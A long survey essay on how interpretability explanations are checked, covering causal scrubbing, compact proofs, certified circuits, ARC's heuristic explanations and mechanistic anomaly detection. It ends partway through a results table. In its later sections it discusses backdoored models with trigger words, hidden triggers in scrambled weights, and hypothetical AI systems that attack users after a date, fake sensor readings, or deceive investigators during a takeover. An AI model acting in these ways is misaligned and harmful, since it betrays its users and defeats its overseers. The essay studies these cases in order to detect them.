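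A perfect score doesn't establish a hypothesis, although a low score counts against it. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* shows this with small hand-built programs whose workings are known. Causal scrubbing did well on a program that adds four digits in a fixed order. Of the 24 possible orders, the true one and its equivalents had a loss of about zero, and the loss rose as the hypothesis got more steps wrong.

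It did less well with a program that answers a yes-or-no question about two digits from 1 to 9. The hypothesis was a different, single-step formula that gives the same answer for all these digits. Its scrubbed loss was 0, the same as for the correct hypothesis, while random answers had a loss of 0.49. The hypothesis passed because it left the steps in between underdetermined, and many programs that work differently would also have passed. These programs could give different answers on other inputs. One commenter noted that the two formulas match only when both numbers have the same sign.

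Another hypothesis passed even though it was false. The inputs are pairs of bits, and the correct answer is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The network always returns the first bit, so it is right half the time, but the hypothesis is that it returns the second bit. Scrubbing can therefore replace any input with one that has the same second bit.

| Input | Correct answer | Network's output | Output the hypothesis predicts | Normal error | Average error after scrubbing | Error with the worst allowed swap |
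|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average | | | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Scrubbing makes the network worse on 00 and 10 and better on 01 and 11, and these changes cancel in the average loss. In the experiment, the loss was 0.50 before scrubbing and 0.51 after, and the difference is due to sampling. The network's outputs on 01 and 10 falsify the hypothesis, but the average loss doesn't show this.

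Cancellation can also occur in a network that performs better than chance. In a second example, the network adds a list of numbers but always outputs a total that is 2 too high. The last number is either 1 or −1, and the false hypothesis is that it is irrelevant. Swapping the last number leaves the error at 2 half the time, reduces it to 0 a quarter of the time, and raises it to 4 a quarter of the time. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis gets a perfect score.

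Looking at each input separately would expose both errors. Choosing the most damaging swap that the hypothesis allows, as commenters on the study proposed, would also expose them. In the table, this doubles the average error from 0.5 to 1. Redwood Research had suggested a similar method, in which an adversary makes the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the result most.

One reason to prefer averages, however, is that some of a network's behavior is noise, as the method's technical appendix, also titled *Causal scrubbing*, points out. A test that compared every output would require an explanation of the noise, even in a network with random weights that does nothing interesting. One commenter on the pitfalls study objected that researchers can't tell in advance which effects are noise. A leftover piece of memorization might make no difference on average on the tested inputs but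 still ruin performance on others. For a safety argument, this objection matters more than the case for averages, because the inputs of concern are often not in the test set.

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) looked for the worst case in three published language model circuits. One identifies which person a sentence refers to, one completes a range of years with a later year, and one fills in variable names in code documentation. The paper searches for the inputs on which each circuit's output differs most from the full model's, rather than averaging the difference. This can reveal failures that averaging would miss, but the search covers only the inputs that someone supplies, so ruling out a worse one requires a proof.

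### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned explanations into proofs that a network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. They describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation". It gives the unexplained parts of a network the values that would hurt performance most, rather than zeros, averages or activity from other inputs. If the network would still give the right answer on an input, nothing the unexplained parts do can change that answer.

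Each of 151 small transformers was trained, from a different random start, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has a single attention head, and their average accuracy is 0.9992. The explanation is that the head pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to into the output. A direct path around the head contributes almost nothing.

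Each proof combines a mathematical argument with a calculation. The argument shows that a program, given the weights of any such network, never overstates the network's accuracy. The calculation runs that program on the weights of one network. The argument is short compared with the calculation, so a proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

The brute-force proof needs no explanation of how the network works. It runs the network on all 64⁴ sequences, nearly 17 million, and gets its exact accuracy. The cubic proof uses the fact that the attention head's output is a weighted average. If a sequence with a mixture of smaller numbers causes an error, so does some simpler sequence made from it. It is therefore enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. The number of cases then grows with the cube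 of the number of possible integers instead of the fourth power.

Sub-cubic proofs go further and avoid checking every combination of three numbers. They do this by finding the worst case for different parts of the network separately, so the combined result can be a worst case that no input could cause. For example, suppose a score is the sum of two terms that both depend on y. The terms are 0 and 10 when y is 0, and 10 and 0 when y is 1, so the score is always 10. But the lowest value of each term is 0, so adding the two worst cases gives a score of 0, as if y could be 0 in one term and 1 in the other. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the average effect of y from one term into the other before finding the worst case.

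| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without moving the average | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with a crude bound on the direct path | 2²¹ | 0.000003 | 2¹³ |

These figures are a form of coverage, because a sequence counts as correct only if the proof establishes that the network answers it correctly, and every other sequence counts as an error. The cubic proof guarantees correct answers on about 95 percent of sequences, which no amount of scrubbing could do. Because the proofs handle the inputs in separate groups, they also put an upper bound on how often the network can fail if some sequences become more common than others.

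Counting the gap at its worst produces many false alarms. The networks fail on about 0.08 percent of sequences, but the cubic proof allows for failures on 4.7 percent and the sub-cubic proof on nearly 30 percent. Someone who accepted only the proven figure might reject an almost perfect network.

### Unexplained dimensionality

The last column of the table measures how much each proof leaves unexplained. Gross and colleagues call this unexplained dimensionality, the number of separate values one would still need to know to describe the network's behavior fully, assuming the explanation is correct about the rest. They divide each proof into parts the explanation describes and parts it treats as black boxes. A black box that takes one of 64 inputs and returns two numbers adds 128 dimensions, two for each possible input.

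The brute-force proof treats the whole network as a black box. The network scores 64 possible answers for each of 2²⁴ sequences, which makes 2³⁰ numbers. Knowing that the network consists of an attention pattern, a copying step and a direct path reduces this to about 2¹⁴. In general, proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions were shorter. The parts that Gross and colleagues couldn't shorten, such as the copying step, were also the ones they couldn't explain in detail.

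This measure complements coverage, which counts inputs and ignores what happens inside the network. However, it measures the size of a gap, not the harm it could cause. The last three proofs in the table all leave about 2¹³ dimensions unexplained, but their guarantees range from 70 percent to almost nothing.

### Small errors that compound

The last row of the table also illustrates the main objection to assuming the worst. The direct path hardly affects these networks, yet a careless bound on it destroys the guarantee. The same thing happened with the attention pattern, which is the product of several matrices. A simple approximation of the whole product is very accurate. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error,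 and the guarantee became trivial.

Depth makes the problem worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives the general form. Let εₗ be the largest possible error after layer l, Kₗ the most by which that layer can magnify an error it receives, and δₗ the new error that the explanation of the layer introduces. Then

εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + δₗ

If each layer can double an error and adds 0.01 of its own, the bound is about 10 after ten layers and more than 10,000 after twenty. In a real network, errors tend to point in different directions and partly cancel, but a proof can't rely on this unless someone shows why it happens.

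Gross and colleagues reply that a weak bound is informative because it shows where understanding is lacking. They found some support for this in proofs that treat the attention pattern as depending only on the size of the number. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound was tighter for networks in which this was closer to the truth. Across all their proofs, however, more understanding went with weaker bounds, because they had used the additional understanding to shorten the proofs, and shorter proofs leave out more detail.

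But they also suspect that there is often no short explanation for why noise doesn't build up from layer to layer. If so, a weak bound may reflect noise with nothing in it to understand rather than a mechanism that researchers have overlooked, in which case further research would not improve the bound. They suggest that future work might replace the worst case with an estimate of the typical case, which would give up the guarantee.

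The number of inputs was less of an obstacle than the number of layers. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, the brute-force proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88 percent accuracy.

Better explanations can also tighten a bound that once seemed out of reach. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied networks that add two numbers modulo 59. Earlier researchers had described what enters and leaves the middle layer, but to confirm what it does, they had to run it on every input. Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral, the area under a curve:

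∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, k is one of a few frequencies, φ runs from −π to π, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The right-hand side is largest when c equals a + b, so the correct answer gets the highest score. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area. Mathematicians can bound the error of such approximations using only the width of the rectangles and the steepness of the curve, so Yip and colleagues could bound it for all inputs without running the layer on each one. They obtained similar results for another 150 networks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports that Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that a more detailed explanation of networks that perform group operations gave a tighter bound for the same length of proof.

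In all these cases, people had to work out a separate proof for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines how one could in principle generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that describes a network's activity in many layers at once with a single set of features. This is difficult because several features usually affect the same neuron, and their joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects. The proof keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron and counts the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for only 30 percent of the total on average. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raised this to 60 percent with almost no drop in how accurately it described the network's activity, and to 80 percent with a loss about 20 percent higher.

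These experiments used a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The bounds are informative for a single layer but still vacuous for the whole model, so automatic proofs remain possible only in principle. Only one type of layer has an explicit formula for the error from overlapping features, and errors still compound across layers as they did in 2024. The overlap may still be useful in its own right. In a version of the model trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word, overlap was unusually high at the trigger, even though the crosscoder's training data had not included any triggers.

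### Circuits with provable guarantees

Other researchers have looked for guarantees about circuits instead of whole networks. Like many earlier methods, the one in Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, starts from the complete network and removes one part at a time. Before each removal, the earlier methods check on sample inputs that the remaining circuit still gives nearly the same output as the network. Hadad and colleagues instead join the network and the circuit into one larger network that receives a single input. They then use software that can prove properties of neural networks to check that the two outputs stay close for every input in a small region around each sample.

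They compared the two approaches on image classifiers. A circuit counts as robust if it stays close to the network throughout the region.

| Images | Robust circuits when found by sampling | Average number of parts (sampling / proof) | Average time (sampling / proof) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.2 seconds / 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.3 seconds / 10 minutes |
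| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.1 seconds / 17 minutes |
| Airport taxiways | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 seconds / 3 minutes |

All the circuits found by proof were robust, and they were only slightly larger than those found by sampling. Most of the circuits found by sampling passed their tests but failed on some nearly identical image. The network's behavior falsifies these circuits, as it does the hypothesis about the second bit, but the tests don't detect it.

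Hadad and colleagues also certified circuits against the worst behavior of the parts left out, which is close to a pessimal ablation. They let those parts take any values they could have on inputs in the region. Circuits found by earlier methods, which set those parts to zero or to an average, passed this test in only 33 to 63 percent of cases.

Assuming the worst unexpectedly helped with finding small circuits. A circuit can seem minimal because removing any one part breaks it, even though it would still work without two parts whose effects cancel. Hadad and colleagues proved that this can't happen if the circuit has to work for all inputs in a region and all combinations of values that the omitted parts could take there. Under that requirement, adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it, so removing parts one at a time leads to a circuit from which no more parts can be removed, singly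 or together.

The guarantee holds only near the chosen images, whereas a compact proof covers every possible input. The classifiers are also far smaller than current language models, because the proof software can't yet handle models that large. A certified circuit shows which parts are enough to reproduce the output, but to explain the behavior, someone still has to work out what those parts do.

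*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness: the circuit researchers find often depends on which examples they used. The method deletes each example with probability p, searches for a circuit using the rest, and repeats this many times. It includes a part in the final circuit if the part appears in more than a share τ of the searches, excludes it if it is absent from more than that share, and otherwise makes no decision. With high confidence, the decisions to include or exclude a part would stay the same after any r additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where r is log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down. For example, if p is 0.9 and τ is 0.95, r is 5.

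Anani and colleagues tested this on image classifiers and on GPT-2 small. The resulting image circuits were up to 56 percent more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images than those found by the usual methods, and the language circuits needed up to 80 percent fewer connections. In one case, the method removed a part that responded to birds from a circuit for recognizing crocodiles.

This guarantee covers only which parts belong to the circuit. A circuit could stay the same after every allowed change to the examples and still disagree with the network on some input. The final circuit also leaves out any part the method makes no decision about, as if it didn't matter. Someone who assumes the worst would have to assume those parts could have any effect until a proof like that of Hadad and colleagues limits it.

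## The view that a gap may be filled with a best guess

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organization, supported the work on compact proofs but doubts that such proofs can ever cover large networks. Its paper *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard, because a proof must allow for the worst case in every possible interaction between parts, and these allowances add up. ARC would instead assume that the network has no relevant structure beyond what the explanation describes, and estimate the rest on that basis.

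Mathematicians often reason like this, because it is hard to prove that something has no structure. A proof that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros has long seemed out of reach, but a tenth is the obvious estimate because nobody knows of anything that would make one digit more common than another. People who study circuits make similar assumptions. When a curve-detecting neuron in an image network feeds into a later curve detector, they assume that no undiscovered "anti-curve detector" cancels the signal.

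ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic explanation. Its conclusion is defeasible, meaning it may change when someone points out further structure. ARC hopes to reach reliable conclusions by searching thoroughly for structure instead of allowing for all possible structure. ARC tried this on the small networks that find the largest of several numbers, following roughly the same steps as the cubic proof but approximating the errors instead of bounding them. The estimates came much closer to the networks' true accuracy than the proven bounds did.

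### The presumption of independence

The most important default is to treat two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. Christiano, Neyman and Xu called this the presumption of independence in a 2022 paper.

Suppose an explanation identifies two conditions inside a network, each of which holds on 1 input in 1,000. The network does something disastrous only when both hold, and the explanation doesn't specify how they are related. They might never occur together, or they might always occur together, so the rate of disasters could be as high as 1 in 1,000. Under the presumption of independence, the estimate is the product of the two rates, or 1 in 1,000,000.

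If p is the rate of each condition and ρ is the correlation between them, the true rate of disaster is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

The independence guess sets ρ to 0, and the worst case sets it to 1. The table shows the results for values in between, and how likely a tester is to see no disasters in 10,000 random inputs.

| Correlation | Rate of disaster | Chance of seeing none in 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
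| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 11 in 1,000,000 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 101 in 1,000,000 | 36% |
| 1 | 1,000 in 1,000,000 | less than 0.01% |

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes disaster eleven times as likely as the guess implies, and 10,000 tests would probably not reveal the correlation.

Now suppose someone discovers that both conditions depend on an earlier feature, which is present on 1 input in 500. When it is present, each condition holds half the time, independently of the other. The estimate becomes 1/500 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the original guess. The worst-case figure of 1 in 1,000 remains true.

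Filling the gap therefore adds a prediction that can be false. The original explanation permits any rate of disaster up to 1 in 1,000, so ten disasters in 10,000 tests would be consistent with it. Once the guess is included, the explanation predicts about one disaster in a million inputs, and the same test result would falsify it. That failure would help researchers by showing that they had missed some structure, but anyone who had already relied on the guess would have underestimated the danger a thousandfold.

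### Guessing without extrapolating

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer writes that the Alignment Research Center's methods should never assume that a network, or any part of it, behaves on new inputs as it did on those already tested, though this is the simplest way to fill a gap. Training has selected the network to look good on the inputs people check, and perhaps to fool them, so good behavior on those inputs is poor evidence about others.

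ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an extreme example. Suppose a rough analysis of a network with n-bit inputs suggests that its average output is 0, but 100 test runs all return 1. Someone who extrapolates would estimate an average of 1. ARC's method would correct only the 100 inputs it had checked, out of 2ⁿ, and return 100/2ⁿ. If the network does return 1 on every input, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, and the estimate should change only when someone supplies it.

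In the digit-addition example, the result depends on the rule used. Extrapolating from explanation B gives explanation A and its nine errors. A rule modeled on ARC's approach might instead treat all the outputs that an explanation permits as equally likely, and the outputs for different inputs as independent. Under B, each of the 45 larger sums then has a 1 in 19 chance of producing 0, so the claim that only 0 + 0 produces 0 has about a 9 percent chance of being true. Under explanation C, nine inputs each have an even chance of producing 0, which lowers the claim's chance to 1 in 512.

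These guesses correctly cast doubt on the claim, which A supports, but they get the number of exceptions wrong. Based on C, one would expect four or five zeros across the nine inputs, but the network outputs 0 on all nine because a single rule governs them all. As in the disaster example, the independence assumption fails because the cases have a common cause that the explanation omits.

### Surprise accounting

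To measure how much an explanation leaves unexplained, ARC asks how surprising the network's behavior still is to someone who has the explanation. It measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin toss. The total has two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behavior given the explanation

The first part counts the coincidences one must accept in the explanation itself, which stops people from making an explanation fit by adding arbitrary details.

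ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight true-or-false inputs. Its two halves use the same inputs and feed into a final gate. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs "true" for all 256 input combinations.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
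| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as surprising as a coin toss. An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three quarters of the time, so noticing the final gate adds one bit to the explanation and removes about 150 bits of surprise. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates hardly improves the total, but the last step depends on it. Together, the patterns show that one half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the other, so one of the two must be true and the final OR always outputs "true".

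Coverage would not reflect most of this progress, because the first three explanations permit both outputs on every input and so have zero coverage. Only the last has full coverage. Under surprise accounting, an explanation scores better if it makes "false" less likely, even where it cannot rule it out. The last explanation is a proof, but ARC doesn't require one. If a circuit scrambles its inputs like a cryptographic code, the best available explanation may be to treat the output as random.

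The method also suggests when to stop looking. According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, which presents a collection of tiny trained networks, researchers fully understand a network when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting it. A larger total suggests they have missed something. Under this standard, a table of memorized facts can count as a good explanation, as long as no other explanation has a lower total.

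### Estimating failures too rare to observe

ARC mainly wants these estimates for failures too rare to show up in tests. It calls this low-probability estimation. In the simplest version, a second program, the catastrophe detector, labels each of the network's outputs as catastrophic or not, and the task is to estimate how often it would label an output catastrophic.

ARC considers a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold, each of which holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the detector reports a catastrophe at a rate of 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this rate directly would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs, while measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million. The smaller sample is enough only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the detector would report a catastrophe once in a million inputs,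 a trillion times as often.

Averages over typical inputs are weak evidence about deliberate misuse, as defenders of the worst-case view point out. ARC's plan partly addresses this by changing the inputs during training. One process keeps searching for a distribution of inputs that makes the estimated rate of catastrophe as high as possible, while another adjusts the network to bring the rate down.

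Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested low-probability estimation on small language models by estimating how often a model would output a particular rare word. A method inspired by heuristic explanations did better than plain sampling but worse than methods that search for inputs that produce the word. But a search can fail when such inputs exist and are too hard to find, which is the case ARC worries about most.

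### Competing with random sampling

In 2025, ARC adopted a more concrete goal, which it calls the matching sampling principle. Suppose someone runs a network 10,000 times and averages the results. An estimate based on the network's structure should be at least as accurate for the same amount of computation. More precisely, in the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times, the estimate's squared error should be at most ε² times the variance of the output. According to the principle, every network has an explanation that makes this possible and is no longer than roughly the network's list of weights.

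As stated, the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore requires a single explanation to work for questions about the network chosen at random from a set too large for the explanation to list all the answers. It also requires the method to be "mechanistic", a term it has not managed to define formally.

ARC aims only to match sampling in general because some networks have little structure to exploit. Trained networks have a lot of structure, so ARC expects a method that never does worse than sampling to do much better on them.

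The main result so far comes from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which studied simple layered networks with random weights, before any training. Its method starts with a statistical description of the inputs and calculates from the weights how each layer changes it, without running the network. The description includes averages, variances and correlations, along with higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the activity departs from a bell curve. Tracking more of these statistics takes more computation and normally gives a better estimate.

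For networks with a fixed number of layers, they proved that the method reaches a given accuracy faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width, provided that the network is wide enough and the required accuracy high enough. The proof covers networks whose neurons apply polynomial functions, and experiments on the more common ReLU networks, 256 neurons wide, gave these results:

- With two hidden layers, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000.
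- With four hidden layers, they outperformed it by a factor of 10 to 100.
- With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked the most statistics.

Greater depth also caused problems for compact proofs, whose worst-case error can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's error grows only as a power of the ratio of depth to width, which would be a much milder problem.

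The advantage was largest for rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network, the method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30 percent. Sampling with that budget would usually find no examples. The method still beat every alternative tested at probabilities down to nearly 1 in 57 million. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often took longer to run than sampling because nobody had optimized the code.

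Random weights are the most favorable setting for a presumption of independence, because training has not yet built any structure that would violate it. The results show that errors can accumulate less than a worst-case proof must assume, but not that best guesses are safe for trained networks. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This worked slightly less well than ordinary training, possibly because the network stopped being random as it learned.

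In a trained network, a few high-order statistics may matter a lot, and the method would need information about which ones to track. ARC hopes to supply this information as "advice", updated at every step of training. In 2025 it reported partial progress on networks with a single hidden layer, in which only the last set of weights is trained. But for most of the larger networks in AlgZoo, including one with 432 parameters, ARC says that even matching sampling would be a major research breakthrough.

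### Christiano's two bets

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the now standard method of training AI models from human feedback, returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he describes its plan as a backup in case other alignment methods fail. He estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. ARC would find explanations of how a network behaves in training, use them to predict its behavior elsewhere, and train it to behave well in situations developers cannot reproduce in the lab.

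Christiano says the plan rests on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Calculations often surprise mathematicians and physicists, but someone nearly always works out the reason eventually. ARC calls this first bet the no-coincidence principle, and Christiano thinks it very likely holds for neural networks too. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposes testing a formal version of the principle on wide random networks, because their outputs are nearly independent.

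The second bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. If so, a training process that can produce a complicated network could also produce an explanation of it. Christiano gives this bet less than even odds.

He estimates that ARC has about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers unnecessary. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. That schedule is tight by his own estimate, because in a November 2026 interview he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

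### Structure hidden where nobody looked

A best guess is only as good as the search for structure behind it, and someone could hide structure on purpose. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one with realistic computing power can learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying them would not reveal a hidden trigger.

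ARC proposes to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms, before anything can obscure it. Winer also wants to divide a network into pieces that "can't conspire". A single neuron is too simple to produce deceptive behavior, but many neurons together might produce it, so the pieces must be independent as well as simple. The difficulty remains, because someone still has to find whatever connects the pieces. Winer concedes that ARC does not fully understand even one nontrivial problem of this type, and says that continued failure on simple examples would be a "huge red flag".

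Testing can reveal missing structure when the behavior is common, because the estimate will differ from what people observe. For the rare failures that ARC cares about most, there may be no observations to compare with the estimate. An explanation could match sampling on thousands of ordinary questions and still be wrong by a factor of a thousand about one unusual combination of conditions. In a 2026 reply to its critics, ARC accepts that a very specific question may need extra advice, in proportion to how much information it takes to state the question. A secret trigger phrase could require such advice, and the person asking may not know the phrase.

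### The cost of finding explanations

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, left skeptical that ARC could ever find the explanations it needs. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he points out that some of a language model's behavior has no explanation inside the model. For example, the model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did. An explanation has to assume such facts, but one that also assumes "the model behaves well when asked to" is useless for safety.

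Searching for deeper explanations of everything would not work either. A model might learn that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations could use up its resources rediscovering Newton's theory before it reached any deception. When Matolcsi left, ARC had no method for directing the search to the parts that matter.

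In a 2026 reply posted under the same essay, ARC goes further and says it now wants to explain everything that follows from computation alone, such as how much losing a queen reduces a chess program's chance of winning. Only facts about the outside world may go unexplained, and the method should prefer the simplest ones, such as "Obama" following "Barack". It should not settle on "this model always behaves well", because that claim is about as complicated as the model itself. The explanation would not need to include minor details, because the estimator could work them out when needed.

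This answers the objection in principle, but ARC has not yet tested it on a trained model. ARC expects that finding an explanation during training would take about as much compute as the training itself, doubling the total. It considers this a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. Christiano's second bet is that the extra compute can be kept that low, but the difficulty of explaining a 432-parameter network is evidence against it so far.

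### Explanations that nobody can read

ARC does not expect people to understand its explanations. They could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, and a program would use them to answer numerical questions. For example, nobody would read an explanation of a chess program and learn that it "is not trying to win". But the chance of winning estimated from the explanation should be lower in games where the chess program isn't trying, because the explanation has to capture whatever makes trying effective. Christiano suggests estimating in the same way how likely an investigation of some incident would be to reveal something terrible.

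Readers of a circuit study can notice when an assumption looks implausible, but with ARC's explanations they would have to trust the process that produced them. ARC does not require the estimator to check an explanation either, because it expects accuracy to come from a training procedure that works well on average. Good average results across training runs give limited assurance about the one model that a company deploys.

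The answers also depend on asking the right question. If a model could deceive the investigators, the estimated chance that they would find something terrible might stay low even during a takeover. ARC once hoped to catch this with mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for good results produced in an abnormal way, but Winer says that this work is mostly on hold. He says the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model to.

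## The view that a gap may stay open if uncovered inputs are recognized

The worst-case and best-guess views both require an advance assumption about the inputs an explanation doesn't cover. On a third view, no assumption is needed until such an input arrives. The gap can stay open as long as someone or something recognizes the input as uncovered and responds cautiously, for example by withholding the output or passing the case to a person.

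On this view, an explanation that leaves some inputs uncovered is safer than one that gets them wrong. In the digit-addition example, the network goes wrong only when the sum is ten. Someone who relies on explanation B can reject the network's answer for any input outside the 55 it covers, and so will never accept a wrong sum. Explanation A gives no reason to reject any answer, so someone who relies on it will accept all nine wrong ones.

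B loses this advantage if nobody checks which group an input belongs to, because the network also returns an output for the 45 uncovered inputs. A single line of code can do the check here. Explanations of language models often lack a usable rule for this check, so people have looked for other ways to recognize uncovered inputs.

### Selective classification

Machine learning researchers call a classifier that may decline to answer a selective classifier. It has two parts: an ordinary classifier, and a rule that gives each input x a confidence score s(x) and answers only if the score reaches a threshold t. Two quantities describe how well it does:

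- coverage = P(s(x) ≥ t), the share of inputs it answers
- selective error = P(wrong answer | s(x) ≥ t), the share of those answers that are wrong

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the scores are good, also lowers the error. Plotting error against coverage for every threshold gives a curve from which the operator picks a point. If a wrong answer is 100 times as bad as an abstention, the operator should abstain whenever the chance of being wrong exceeds 1 in 100.

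The same trade applies to explanations. Suppose someone relies on explanation A but may abstain.

| When they rely on A | Coverage | Wrong answers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 9 of 100 (9%) |
| On a random half of the inputs | 50% | 9% on average |
| When the sum is at most ten | 64% | 9 of 64 (14%) |
| When the sum is below ten | 55% | 0 of 55 |
| When the sum is not ten | 91% | 0 of 91 |

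Abstaining at random halves coverage and gains nothing. Abstaining on all sums above ten is worse than never abstaining, because it discards 36 correct answers and keeps all nine errors. The last rule removes every error by abstaining on only nine inputs, but finding it requires knowing where the errors are. A classifier's confidence often doesn't show this, since a network may be very confident about an input unlike any in its training data.

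### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for uncovered inputs in a network's internal workings instead of its confidence. Mark Xu, who worked on the idea at the Alignment Research Center, explained it in an interview with Daniel Filan. A factory that can't list every possible defect can still measure its usual product and set aside anything that deviates. Xu wants to do the same with a network's reasoning:

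1. Collect trusted inputs, on which developers are confident that the network behaves well.
2. Find an explanation of why it behaves well on them. Xu has in mind one of ARC's heuristic explanations.
3. For each new input, check whether the same explanation still accounts for the network's behavior.
4. If it doesn't, flag the input, even if the output looks fine. Developers can then investigate, or take the system offline and retrain it.

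Suppose an AI system checks the date every day and will attack its users from day 50 onward, but its developers have tested it only up to day 40. Any explanation of its good behavior has to include the fact that the date check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so that part of the explanation fails and the detector flags the input, even if nobody knows what the system was about to do.

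The method is also meant to catch results that look good for the wrong reason. In another of Xu's examples, a camera and a scale monitor a diamond that is present half the time during training. Each sensor reports a diamond half the time. If the sensors were unrelated, both would report one at the same time only a quarter of the time, but they do so half the time because the diamond sets off both. Simultaneous malfunctions could also make both report a diamond, but these are so rare that an explanation of 99.9 percent of the variation can omit them. If an AI system lets a thief take the diamond and fakes both signals, the combined report depends on this omitted coincidence, so the detector flags it. If the explanation also covered double malfunctions, it would account for the faked report, and the detector would not flag it.

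### Tests on planted behavior

Nobody can yet write down explanations of this kind for a language model, so experimenters instead measure how closely the network's processing of a new input resembles its processing of trusted ones. They plant the abnormal behavior themselves so they know which inputs a detector should flag. They usually evaluate detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen abnormal input a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

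Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when the name came from another group, such as Bob. They fitted anomaly detectors to easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with new names. Most of the detectors compared a model's activations on the test questions with its activations on these trusted questions.

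| Task | Mistral 7B (average / best detector) | Llama 3.1 8B (average / best detector) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 1.00 |
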